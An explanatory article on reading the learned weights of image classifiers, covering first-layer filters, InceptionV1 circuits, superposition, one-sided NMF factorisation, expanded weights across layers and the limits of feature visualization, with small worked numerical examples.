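# Visualising neural network weights and what they reveal about learned computation

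## What weights are and why those of hidden layers are hard to read

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of simple units, called neurons, which combine the outputs of neurons in the layer before it. A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one neuron's output counts towards another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs fit the task. A photograph classifier, for example, is trained until it labels most photographs correctly. After training, the weights stay fixed and, together with the architecture (the plan of which layers feed which), determine the network's output for any input.

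Anyone who has a trained network has a complete description of what it computes, in the form of a file of numbers, but the file means nothing to a reader as it stands. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, have mostly recorded what happens inside a network as it processes particular inputs. In a smaller body of work, researchers draw the weights themselves as pictures and try to work out the computation from them. They share the goal of mechanistic interpretability generally, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Most of the visual methods come from studies of image classifiers, where the obstacles to reading weights are also easiest to see.

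### From a neuron to a weight tensor

A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ typically computes

y = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where b is a bias, a learned constant that shifts the point at which the neuron starts to respond. The outer operation, which replaces a negative sum with zero, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Other non-linear functions can take its place, but some such function has to be there. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without the non-linear step a network of fifty layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not.

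The ReLU also makes the signs of the weights easy to interpret in the hidden layers, those between the input and the final output. A neuron there receives inputs that are zero or positive, so an active input pushes the sum up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls these effects excitation and inhibition, terms borrowed from neuroscience. Among the curve detectors it describes, for example, an early one excites a later one of similar orientation and inhibits one of the opposite orientation.

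Image classifiers rely heavily on convolutional layers. Such a layer computes a set of feature maps, or channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern is present at each position in the image. The same weights apply at every position, so only relative position matters. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, give the shape of the weights between two convolutional layers as relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel: an array with four dimensions, or a four-dimensional tensor. Written out, the value of channel k at position (p, q) is

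y[p, q, k] = max(0, b[k] + Σ W[i, j, c, k] · x[p + i, q + j, c])

where the sum runs over the offsets i and j and over every input channel c. With a 5 × 5 window, i and j each run from −2 to 2. Because one set of weights produces the whole of channel k, researchers commonly call the channel itself a neuron.

Fixing k leaves a three-dimensional block of all the weights on neuron k's inputs. Fixing c as well leaves a flat grid of 25 numbers, which can be printed as a small picture. This grid shows where, relative to neuron k's own position, one other neuron excites or inhibits it.

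### Why the first layer is easy

The first layer's weights can be viewed without any special method. Its input is the image itself, with red, green and blue channels, so each neuron's block of weights, or filter, already has the shape of a small colour image. The filter can be shown as a picture by rescaling its weights to a displayable range, with zero at mid-grey. AlexNet, the classifier whose success in 2012 turned computer vision towards deep networks, has 96 such filters, each 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* describes them as oriented edge and frequency detectors alongside colour-opponent blobs, which set one colour against another.

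A drawing of a first-layer filter is informative because it shows the pattern of pixels that the neuron responds to most strongly. Before the ReLU, and leaving the bias aside, the neuron's output is the inner product of its weights with a patch of pixels, which is found by multiplying the two arrays number by number and adding up the results. Among all patches with the same sum of squared values, the one proportional to the weights gives the largest output. For example, a filter might have positive weights on the left half and matching negative weights on the right. A uniform grey patch gives a sum of about zero because the halves cancel. A patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives a large positive sum, and its mirror image gives a negative sum, which the ReLU turns into zero. The filter therefore detects an edge of one particular polarity, which a person can see from the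 drawing.

Filters like these appear in many networks. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) makes the stronger claim that oriented edges always appear in the first layer, whatever the architecture and training data, along with opposing colours if the images have colour. Fleuret's *Looking at parameters* shows edge-like patterns even in a small convolutional network (a LeNet) trained on handwritten digits.

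Filters in the second layer can no longer be displayed as colour images. AlexNet's second layer has 256 filters of size 5 × 5 × 48, and a colour image has only three channels. (The depth is 48 and not 96 because AlexNet's designers split the network into two branches.) One could print each filter as 48 grey squares, or 12,288 squares for the whole layer, but a bright cell in the seventeenth square would mean only that the neuron responds to more of channel seventeen at that position. To interpret this, the reader would also need to know what channel seventeen represents. Fleuret finds LeNet's second layer harder to interpret both because it has more input channels and because its inputs are activations that have already passed through a non-linearity. Later networks have hundreds of input channels in a layer. Lecture slides by Farhadi and Pratt (2026) show raw filters from the second and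 third layers of a network with the comment that they are "not that interesting".

Zeiler and Fergus observed in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that visualisation mostly stopped at the first layer, where projection back to pixels is possible. Voss and colleagues found much the same in 2021. Researchers printed first-layer filters, reasoned by hand about the weights of toy networks, and reported aggregate statistics, but rarely looked at individual weights between hidden layers.

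### Weights, activations, gradients and attributions

Researchers draw several other quantities in much the same way as weights, and the pictures are easy to confuse.

An activation is a neuron's output on a given input. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that shows the activations in every layer live while a webcam runs. When someone moves in front of the camera, the activations change while the weights stay fixed. A gradient is the rate at which a chosen output would rise, at a given input, for a tiny increase in some chosen quantity. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while interpretability work more often takes them with respect to pixels or activations. An attribution is a share of the credit for an output on a given input. There are several rules for dividing the credit, and the attribution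 depends on which is used. A common one multiplies each input by its gradient.

A neuron with two inputs and no bias is enough to separate the four. Let y = max(0, 2a − 3b).

| Object | What it depends on | a = 4, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a and b | training | 2 and −3 | 2 and −3 |
| Activation y | weights and input | 5 | 0 |
| Gradients of y for a and b | weights, input, and the choice of output and variable | 2 and −3 | 0 and 0 |
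| Attributions of y to a and b | the same, and a rule for sharing credit | 8 and −3 | 0 and 0 |

In the last column, the neuron outputs zero because of b. If b were zero, it would output 2. Yet this attribution rule assigns b nothing, because small changes to b make no difference while the sum is well below zero. The weight of −3 shows that b inhibits the neuron, whether or not it does so on a given input. But the weights don't show how often a and b are large, or whether they are ever large together, and finding that out requires data.

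Much of the appeal of studying weights is that, unlike activations, they don't change with the inputs run through the network. A pattern in the activations may come entirely from the inputs. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a model that computes a function of two numbers, x and y, where every data point lies on a complicated curve. Someone who analyses the activations may find the curve and conclude that the model learned it, even though the model might not represent it at all.

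### The comparison with a compiled program

Voss and colleagues compare the weights to a compiled binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from a program, without the program's variable names and comments. Reverse engineers work out what a program does from such files. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares the network's parameters to the binary and its architecture to the processor that runs it. He compares the activations to the program's memory, and a neuron, or a direction across several neurons, to a variable.

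Olah uses the analogy with computer programs to address the size of a network's input space. AlexNet's input has 150,528 dimensions, and the volume of such a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody will understand the function by trying inputs. Many ordinary programs can't be understood that way either, but people still manage to reverse-engineer them because the code is a finite description whose length does not grow with the number of possible inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though it can be very long, with hundreds of billions of parameters in the largest language models of the time. Olah points out that a compiled operating system is also very large.

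Olah argues that a parameter makes sense only to someone who understands the activations on either side of it, just as an instruction such as y = x + 5 is useless to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for.

Reverse engineers of software have one advantage over people who study network weights, because a binary came from source code that a person could read. Olah acknowledges in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that nothing like source code came between a network's training objective and its parameters. It is therefore a hypothesis that a network's weights can be turned into something readable, and the evidence for it has to come from the networks.

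### Naming the units: InceptionV1

Voss and colleagues try to address three obstacles to reading the weights of hidden layers: the meaning of the units is unknown, the interactions that matter often pass through other layers, and there are very many weights.

Olah's slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describe first-layer weights as "contextualized automatically", because they connect to pixels and we already know what a red pixel is. In any other layer, one has to understand the neurons before the weights. Olah and his collaborators, then at OpenAI, tried to do this for InceptionV1, the network that won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2014. It has around 10,000 neurons, in layers with names such as mixed3b and mixed4c, few enough for a group to examine one at a time. They published the results from 2020 onwards in the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the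 online journal Distill. When he made the slides, Olah considered about 3,000 neurons quite well understood, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

On this approach, understanding a neuron means identifying its feature, the property of the input that the neuron represents. For example, each curve detector in mixed3b responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own orientation. A direction across several neurons can also represent a feature. But "feature" is hard to define. Olah points out that if any function of the input counts, then so does an arbitrary mixture such as a "car and cat detector". If only properties with human names count, the definition excludes anything a network may have learned that humans have no concept for. He prefers to describe features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, but admits that this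 is fuzzier.

Feature visualization supplies a provisional name for a neuron. The method starts from an image, computes how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Zeiler and Fergus, who cite a version of the idea from 2009, complain that the resulting image gives no information about the variations a neuron tolerates. It does establish a causal link, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. Olah's example is neuron 409 in layer mixed4b. The photographs that activate it strongly show dog heads, but these include snouts and fur, so the neuron might be detecting snouts or some fur texture peculiar to heads. The optimised image contains snout, eyes and fur in a global arrangement, which favours the dog head. Voss and colleagues treat such images as automatic variable names and print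 them beside the weights in their diagrams. Rohin Shah found it "a bit shocking how helpful this is" when he summarised the work for his *Alignment Newsletter*.

We can interpret the weight between two neurons once we know what each neuron detects. For example, a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars. Wheel features excite it at the bottom of its input region, and car-window features excite it at the top. These features and their connecting weights form a circuit, which means that together they carry out a computation, in this case roughly "windows above wheels".

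Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 55 in mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to check whether these shared some subtle property, and found none. The visualizations showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and we can't separate them from its value alone.

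They explain this by superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. For example, mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer has no pure car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. A layer of n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, so it can store extra features with some overlap. The overlap does little harm when the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs, because a later layer can still recover each of them. The clean car detector in mixed4c suggests that the network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them.

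Some researchers doubt that neurons have meanings to find. They argue that networks respond mainly to texture or to imperceptible patterns, and that apparently meaningful neurons are often misread. Misreading a neuron also means misinterpreting every weight attached to it. Olah and colleagues acknowledge these doubts and label their own claims speculative. As a test, they propose that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

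### Indirect connections and the number of weights

Even if every neuron in a network had a clear and correct name, the connection of interest might not appear in any single tensor. InceptionV1's curve detectors, for example, sit in a branch where a 1 × 1 convolution compresses the input into a small number of channels, called a bottleneck, and a 5 × 5 convolution then processes the result. The bottleneck channels carry so much compressed information that they are often polysemantic, so the weights leading out of them are hard to interpret. Voss and colleagues therefore multiply the two sets of weights together to get "expanded weights", which connect the wide layer before the bottleneck to the curve detectors. These weights only approximate what the network does, because the product leaves out the ReLU between the two convolutions.

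Hidden-layer weights are also hard to read because there are so many of them. AlexNet's second layer alone has 307,200. Voss and colleagues mostly look at the largest weights, and sometimes factorise a block of weights into a few components. Selecting the largest leaves a long tail of small weights unexamined, and the researchers say they do not know how much these matter. Polysemantic neurons are one reason they might. If training has spread a feature thinly over many neurons, its connections may consist largely of small weights, and someone who keeps only the large ones could miss the feature entirely.

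## Showing the weights of one hidden layer

A hidden-layer neuron with a 5 × 5 window and 500 input channels has 12,500 input weights. Nobody can take in that many numbers at once, so every picture of them has to merge some and leave out others. *Visualizing Weights* describes how to merge the channels into a few groups, draw only the strongest channels, or turn all the weights at one position into a single image.

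### Merging the channels into three colours

The quickest method uses one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to reduce the 500 input channels to three, so the weights can appear in red, green and blue, much like a first-layer filter.

The first step is to flatten the neuron's weights into a matrix W with one row for each position and one column for each input channel. For the neuron above, W has 25 rows and 500 columns. A computer then looks for two much smaller matrices, S and C, whose product comes as close as possible to W:

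W ≈ SC, where every entry of C is zero or positive

With three factors, C has three rows and S has three columns. Each row of C is a channel factor, a group of input channels and how much of each the group contains. The matching column of S is a spatial factor, which gives the strength of that group's weights, positive or negative, at each position. The three numbers in S for each position become its red, green and blue values, with some convention for negative numbers, such as showing zero as mid-grey.

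*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the Circuits thread, specifies that only the channel factor has to be non-negative, which is why the method is "one-sided". Ordinary NMF requires both factors to be non-negative. That suits activations, which can't be negative after a ReLU, and a notebook for Lucid, a code library for visualising networks, applies it to a layer's activations on a photograph. Weights can be negative, so one of the factors has to allow negative values. Here it is the spatial factor, so a group of channels can excite the neuron in one place and inhibit it in another.

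A small example shows why the constraint is useful. Suppose a neuron has only two positions, left and right, and four input channels. Two channels detect high-frequency texture (fine detail) and two detect low-frequency texture (smooth or blurred areas). Its weights are:

| Position | High 1 | High 2 | Low 1 | Low 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Right | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

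This neuron looks for fine detail on the left and smoothness on the right, like a simplified version of InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to break up a matrix, writes it as a sum of simple parts ordered by size. Here one part is enough, because the second row is the first with its signs reversed. Ignoring scale, the spatial factor is (1, −1) and the channel factor is (0.9, 0.6, −0.4, −0.3). This one part reproduces the matrix exactly, but the channel factor has mixed signs and stands for "fine detail minus smoothness", so a single colour has to represent two kinds of texture.

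One-sided NMF can't use that channel factor. If it has only one factor, the best it can do is (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0), which misses the low-frequency channels and about 18% of the sum of squared weights. With two factors it can reproduce W exactly:

| Channel factor | Spatial factor (left, right) |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (0, 0, 0.4, 0.3) | (−1, 1) |

The two kinds of texture now have separate factors. The high-frequency group excites the neuron on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the low-frequency group does the reverse.

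This separation requires one extra factor, which is the most an exact fit ever needs. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, study the same problem under the name semi-NMF. They prove that a matrix that SVD can reproduce with r parts needs either r or r + 1 factors. It needs only r if all its non-zero columns, drawn as arrows from the origin, point strictly to one side of some plane through the origin. In the example, the high-frequency columns point exactly opposite to the low-frequency ones, so the extra factor is necessary. They also prove that the best fit with r factors is at least as close as SVD's best fit with r − 1. A three-colour picture can therefore capture at least as much of the weights as the two largest parts of the SVD.

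An exact fit doesn't guarantee a clean separation, however. In the example, adding 0.1 to every entry of both channel factors would leave the fit exact, because the spatial factors are opposites and the additions cancel. Both groups would then contain some of all four channels. One remedy is to split W into its positive and negative parts, stack one above the other, and run ordinary NMF on the result. In the example, the clean separation is then the only exact two-factor solution, apart from order and scale. RDocumentation's *nneg* describes a ready-made function for this kind of split. The researchers who studied the high-low frequency detectors also report treating positive and negative influences separately.

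With real weights the fit is only approximate, and a computer has to search for it. One of Gillis and Kumar's algorithms holds C fixed and solves for S by least squares, then holds S fixed and updates C one row at a time, replacing negative values with zero. They find that 100 to 500 rounds of this usually give good results. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even with a single factor, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The search can reach different answers from different starting points, so anyone who sees a pattern in the colours should check that it reappears from a new starting point.

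*Visualizing Weights* shows the result for ten neurons in layer mixed4d, whose weights form clear spatial structures. The picture doesn't reveal what the neurons do, because it doesn't show what red or green stands for. The researchers recommend this kind of picture as a quick check that neurons are learning something, and for looking over many neurons at once. It also makes some patterns obvious, such as the horizontal stripes that *Weight Banding* (2021) investigates in the last layers of many networks.

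A feature visualization of a colour's channel factor can show what the colour stands for. The factor lists the amounts of different neurons, so it defines a direction, and the optimiser can search for an image that strongly activates that mixture. For the high-low frequency detectors, one factor gave an image of generic fine texture and the other an image of generic coarse texture.

### What goes wrong with factors

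A very small number of factors can often account for most of the variation in a neuron's weights, but they may be hard to interpret. The method groups channels whose weights have a similar spatial pattern, even if the channels have different meanings. For example, a neuron that detects vertical boundaries between objects has similar positive weights on detectors for changes from fine to coarse texture and from coarse to fine, because either change is evidence of a boundary. According to *Visualizing Weights*, basic one-sided NMF puts both kinds of detector into one component, even though they detect opposite changes.

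Non-linear steps such as the ReLU also act on each neuron separately, not on a factor as a whole. Suppose a factor combines two channels in equal amounts, and their inputs to the ReLU are 3 and −2. The channels output 3 and 0, which add up to 3. If the ReLU acted on the factor instead, the inputs would be added first and the output would be 1. A factor is therefore a convenient summary of several neurons, and tracing it back through another layer requires returning to those neurons.

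If every neuron has its own factorisation, the colours in one picture are also unrelated to those in the next. A layer of 500 neurons with three factors each would give 1,500 groups, which makes it hard to form a view of the whole model. Researchers can partly reduce this problem by stacking the weights of several neurons into one matrix, so that the neurons share the same channel factors. This works well for a family of similar neurons. For example, two factors were enough to describe much of what six high-low frequency detectors do. But unrelated neurons may have little in common, and the researchers conclude that a broader view requires converting the factors back into neurons.

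### Drawing the strongest channels

The other main approach leaves the neurons unchanged but omits most of them. Researchers pick a neuron, find the input channels with the largest weights into it, and draw each channel's weights as a spatial grid. They place a feature visualization of the input channel next to each grid and one of the receiving neuron at the other end, so that a picture identifies each end of the connection.

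In an example from Olah and colleagues, an early curve detector feeds a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. At each point along the curve, the later neuron responds to a short piece of curve that fits there. If the two detectors differ slightly in orientation, the weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the detectors match better.

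The pattern in a single grid like this could be a coincidence, so it helps to draw many grids side by side in the same format, an arrangement designers call small multiples. *Visualizing Weights* uses one set to show several inputs to neuron 342 in mixed3b. Another set has a family of early curve detectors along one side and a family of later ones along the other, with the weights for each pair where they meet. The pattern of weights there rotates as the orientation of the detectors changes. The grids need a common colour scale, because otherwise a very weak connection can look as strong as the main one.

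The diagram depends on how one defines "largest", since each connection between two channels is a grid of weights. A common measure is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses it to rank the neurons that receive input from its detectors. A grid with one weight of 0.5 and 24 zeros has an L2 norm of 0.5, and so does a grid with 25 weights of 0.1. But if the input channel has an activation of 1 at every position, the first grid adds 0.5 to the neuron's sum and the second adds 2.5.

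We also can't learn much from the size of a weight without knowing the size of the activations it multiplies. Suppose someone doubles all the weights into a channel, doubles its bias, and halves all the weights out of it. The channel's activations double, but every later neuron receives the same input as before, so the network's output doesn't change. The channel may still drop out of the diagram, because its outgoing weights are half as large. Ranking by weight alone is therefore reliable only if the channels have roughly comparable activations, which one can only check by running the network on data.

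### The weights that the diagram leaves out

Even with a good ranking, the small weights below the cut-off may matter. Suppose a neuron has five weights of 0.5 and 500 weights of 0.02. A diagram of only the five large weights would show 86% of the sum of squares, but if every input has an activation of 1, those five contribute 2.5 to the neuron's weighted sum and the small ones contribute 10.

Small weights often have mixed signs and partly cancel. They also tend to matter less when few of their inputs are active at the same time. But if a feature is spread thinly over many neurons, the small weights from those neurons could all push in the same direction whenever the feature is present. Olah and colleagues say they see no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation for curve detectors, but add that there are many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

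Choosing connections by size can also keep useless ones. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), which looks for a small set of connections that is enough to compute a chosen feature, gives the example of a large connection that can affect the feature only through a second, very small one. Removing small weights cuts the second connection but keeps the first, which can then no longer affect the feature. A score that uses gradients can detect this, because the gradient from the feature passes through the small weight before it reaches the large one. But gradients also depend on the input, so this method doesn't use the weights alone. The problem also occurs outside image classifiers. In transformers, the networks behind language models, some large weights are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour.

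### One image for each position

Instead of drawing a grid for each channel, one can take each position in turn and look at the weights on all channels there. In the example with 500 channels, each of the 25 positions has a list of 500 weights. Like a channel factor, this list defines a direction across the neurons of the previous layer. One can therefore look for an image that makes the weighted sum

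W[i, j, 1]·x₁ + W[i, j, 2]·x₂ + … + W[i, j, 500]·x₅₀₀

as large as possible, where x₁ to x₅₀₀ are the channels' activations and i and j give the position. Repeating this for every position produces a grid of 25 images, which show what the neuron looks for in each part of its window.

*Visualizing Weights* demonstrates this with the car neuron, and the images show windows above wheels. Grids drawn for individual channels can show the same arrangement, but only after someone has identified the wheel and window channels. This method doesn't require choosing channels first, and every small weight has some influence on the images.

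This could be particularly useful where a feature is in superposition, like the car feature mixed into dog detectors. If a later neuron used that feature, a diagram of its strongest inputs might be full of dog labels. An image made from the whole list of weights could in principle show a car, because the optimiser would be searching for an input that activates that combination of neurons.

But if a position has positive weights on two unrelated features, a single image may show one of them or an odd mixture, and the researchers warn that the method fails for neurons like these. The image also mainly shows what excites the neuron, because the optimiser avoids whatever would activate the channels with negative weights. Seeing what inhibits the neuron requires reversing all the signs and making another image.

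The images don't show how strong the weights are, either. Dividing all the weights at a position by 100 wouldn't change which image gives the largest weighted sum, but the position would then hardly affect the neuron. A position with small weights can therefore produce an image as vivid as one with large weights, and readers can't tell the two apart unless the display also shows the total size of the weights at each position.

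### How far to trust the labels

All of these methods except the plain three-colour picture rely on feature visualizations to explain what the weights connect. Researchers can reduce the risk of a wrong label in several ways. For the high-low frequency detectors, they generated several images at once for the same neuron and rewarded the optimiser for making them different, which makes a second meaning more likely to show up. They also looked at the photographs that activated the neurons most, and tested the two channel factors on artificial textures of known frequency. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, as their visualizations suggested.

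Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes feature visualizations in the same way as ordinary photographs. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each neuron corresponds to a known class, such as cats. If a visualization of the cat neuron shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as those photographs do. They compared the activations in each layer using rank correlation, scaled so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two photographs of different classes scored 0.

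Through the first two thirds of the network, visualizations scored close to 0 for similarity to photographs of their own class, so a cat visualization was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity rose in the last third, though the researchers point out that similar activations there may have arisen in different ways. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

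This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a visualization of a class to explain how the network recognises photographs of it. The implications for weight diagrams are less clear, since many of them label neurons in early and middle layers. An image that activates a neuron in mixed3b passes through only a few layers to reach it, and the experiment didn't test such images. Geirhos and colleagues chose the last layer because its neurons have known meanings to check against, which hidden neurons lack.

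They also prove that a feature visualization can't guarantee much about a neuron in general. They treat the visualization as the input with the highest activation, and allow a second image for the lowest. They then ask whether someone with both images and their activation values could predict the neuron's response to a new input. Someone who knows only that the function is a neural network can't even reliably tell whether the response will be closer to the highest or the lowest value. Knowing that the function is convex, or that it always rises as its inputs rise, doesn't help. For any such function, there is another with the same two extremes that behaves very differently in between.

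The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that trained neurons usually behave so differently from their visualizations. Someone who reads weights also has more information than the proof allows, because the weights into a neuron show how the network builds it. If a supposed wheel detector has strong weights on curve and circle detectors, arranged in a ring, those weights support the label. But the labels for the curve and circle detectors often come from visualizations too. The evidence from weights is strongest in early layers, where one can trace them back to the pixels, whose meaning is known.

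Deliberate tampering is a separate risk. Geirhos and colleagues and *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* both show that someone can change a model's visualizations to unrelated images with little effect on its performance. Even for ordinary models, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, not to confirm them. They advise combining the images with other evidence, such as photographs that activate the neuron, but note that someone who controls the model can manipulate that evidence too.

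## Combining weights across several layers

A grid of weights between adjacent layers shows a single step of a computation. To see how a neuron depends on features two or more layers back, researchers use expanded weights, which multiply the weights along each path between two neurons and add up the results. This works well when the paths' contributions have the same sign, but contributions of opposite sign can cancel and completely hide a strong connection.

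### Turning two layers into one

Suppose one layer turns its inputs x into hidden activations h, and the next turns h into y. Leaving out the biases, and the ReLU that follows y,

h = ReLU(W₁x) and y = W₂h

Without the ReLU in the first equation, y would equal W₂W₁x, and the single matrix W₂W₁ would connect the inputs directly to y. This matrix contains the expanded weights. Its entry for input c and output k is

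E[k, c] = Σ W₂[k, m] · W₁[m, c]

where the sum runs over every hidden neuron m. Each term represents one path from c to k. If an input has a weight of −0.5 into a hidden neuron, and that neuron has a weight of 0.8 into the output, the path contributes −0.4. The expanded weight is the total over all such paths.

In convolutional layers, the offsets also add up. If the hidden neuron is two positions to the right of the output neuron, and the input is one position to the right of the hidden neuron, the input is three positions to the right of the output. Each position in the expanded grid combines all the paths with the same total offset. A 3 × 3 convolution followed by a 5 × 5 one therefore gives a 7 × 7 grid for each pair of channels.

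*Visualizing Weights* describes a shortcut for computing this sum using gradients. In a linear function, the rate at which an output changes with an input is the weight between them, whatever the input's value. Researchers can therefore make the network linear, choose a neuron at one position, and have software compute its gradient with respect to every activation in an earlier layer. These gradients are the expanded weights. With this method, researchers also don't need to find out which variables in an unfamiliar model's code store the weights.

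Making the network linear means removing each non-linear step or replacing it with the closest linear one. The ReLU is easy to remove by letting negative numbers through. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a small window, needs a substitute because the position of the largest activation changes from image to image. A natural substitute is averaging over the window. For InceptionV1 neurons that apply a 1 × 1 convolution after max pooling, the Circuits researchers draw the same weight at every position in the pooling window, which is equivalent to averaging except for the scale. The biases also disappear, because a constant has no effect on a gradient.

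### What the ReLU would have done

On any given input, the ReLU in effect switches each hidden neuron on or off. The true gradient on that input is

W₂DW₁

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Expanded weights put a 1 everywhere, so they count every path, including paths that are closed on the input in question.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that this is "not a great approximation" of the model's behaviour, but uses it as a guide to counterfactual influence, meaning the effect an earlier neuron would have on a later one if the neurons in between were active.

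*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a review of methods for medical imaging, warns that reading hidden-layer weights may mislead because non-linear steps lie between the layers. This is a bigger problem for expanded weights than for ordinary ones, because an expanded weight spans at least one ReLU and is calculated as if that ReLU were absent. An ordinary weight describes its step exactly, since it multiplies an activation that has already been through its ReLU and the result goes into a plain sum.

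### Skipping the bottlenecks

Expanded weights are particularly useful in InceptionV1 because they skip its 1 × 1 bottlenecks, which save computation. For example, a direct 5 × 5 convolution from 256 input channels to 96 output channels would need 25 × 256 × 96 = 614,400 weights. If a bottleneck first reduces the 256 channels to 32, the two convolutions together need 8,192 + 76,800 = 84,992 weights, about a seventh as many.

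*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a follow-up paper on the network's design, describes this kind of reduction as a special case of factorising a convolution. Nearby activations should be highly correlated, so compressing them before combining them across positions should lose little information. On this view, the 1 × 1 and 5 × 5 convolutions are factors of one large 5 × 5 convolution, and multiplying them recovers the layer we want to read.

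This view also explains why individual bottleneck channels may not be worth labelling. Without a ReLU between the two convolutions, we could replace two bottleneck channels with their sum and difference, adjust the outgoing weights to compensate, and leave the network's output unchanged. The individual channels would have no fixed meaning, but the expanded weights would be the same either way.

But InceptionV1 has a ReLU there, and ignoring it assumes that the bottleneck channels are active whenever the connection matters. Suppose a bottleneck channel has weights of 1 and −1 on inputs a and b, and passes its output on with a weight of 1. The expanded weights are also 1 and −1. If a = 3 and b = 1, both the real network and the linear version pass on 2. If a = 1 and b = 3, the linear version passes on −2 and the real network passes on 0. Reading the expanded weights alone, one would conclude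 that b can reduce the later neuron's total below what other inputs have contributed, but it can only cancel a. How often this matters depends on how often the channel is at zero, and measuring that requires running the network on images.

Bottlenecks can also make the weights look tidier. With only 32 channels in the middle, the expanded weights from 256 channels can contain at most 32 independent patterns across those channels, which makes them easier to factorise into a few groups. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* raises this possibility for its own finding that the detectors' inputs divide cleanly into a high-frequency and a low-frequency group. The researchers found similar groups in other networks without this bottleneck, so the bottleneck alone is unlikely to have produced them.

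### A case where expansion helps

Neuron 208 in mixed3b detects a black-and-white centre. Its five strongest inputs from the previous layer, mixed3a, all compare black and white with colour. A diagram of these connections is accurate but not very informative, because it explains one colour-related neuron in terms of five others.

*Visualizing Weights* therefore expands the weights back to conv2d2, the layer before mixed3a, and draws the eighteen strongest connections in two rows, arranged by a factorisation of the weights. The pattern is simpler at this level, where the connections together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

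The signs of the weights can explain this pattern. A black-and-white detector in mixed3a has large weights from colour features, almost all of them negative. If the detector excites a later neuron, each path from a colour feature through the detector combines a negative weight with a positive one, so their product is negative. Several such detectors contribute negative paths from the same colour features, and these add up.

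The expanded weights show the correct direction of colour's effect, but they don't show how large it will be on a given image. They imply that the effect keeps growing with more colour, but colour can push a black-and-white detector down to zero, after which more colour makes no difference. They also omit biases, and a detector whose large weights are nearly all negative needs something, such as a positive bias, to make it active on a grey patch. A good test would be to show the network patches whose centre goes gradually from grey to coloured and see whether neuron 208's activation falls as predicted.

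### A case where the weights cancel

Neuron 345 in mixed3b detects vertical boundaries. High-low frequency detectors of both polarities strongly excite it. Fine texture on the left excites one kind of detector and inhibits the other.

A miniature version has two inputs, L and R, which measure the fine texture on the left and on the right. Two hidden neurons detect a difference in each direction, and the output adds them:

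A = ReLU(L − R), B = ReLU(R − L), output = A + B

The path from L through A has a weight of 1, and the path from L through B has a weight of −1. They add up to zero. The same is true of R, so both expanded weights are zero. But the network plainly responds to its inputs:

| L | R | A | B | Real output | Output without the ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
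| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is the absolute difference between L and R. No linear weights could reproduce it, because increasing L raises the output when L is larger than R and lowers it when L is smaller. The expanded weights add these two effects together, so neither is visible in them.

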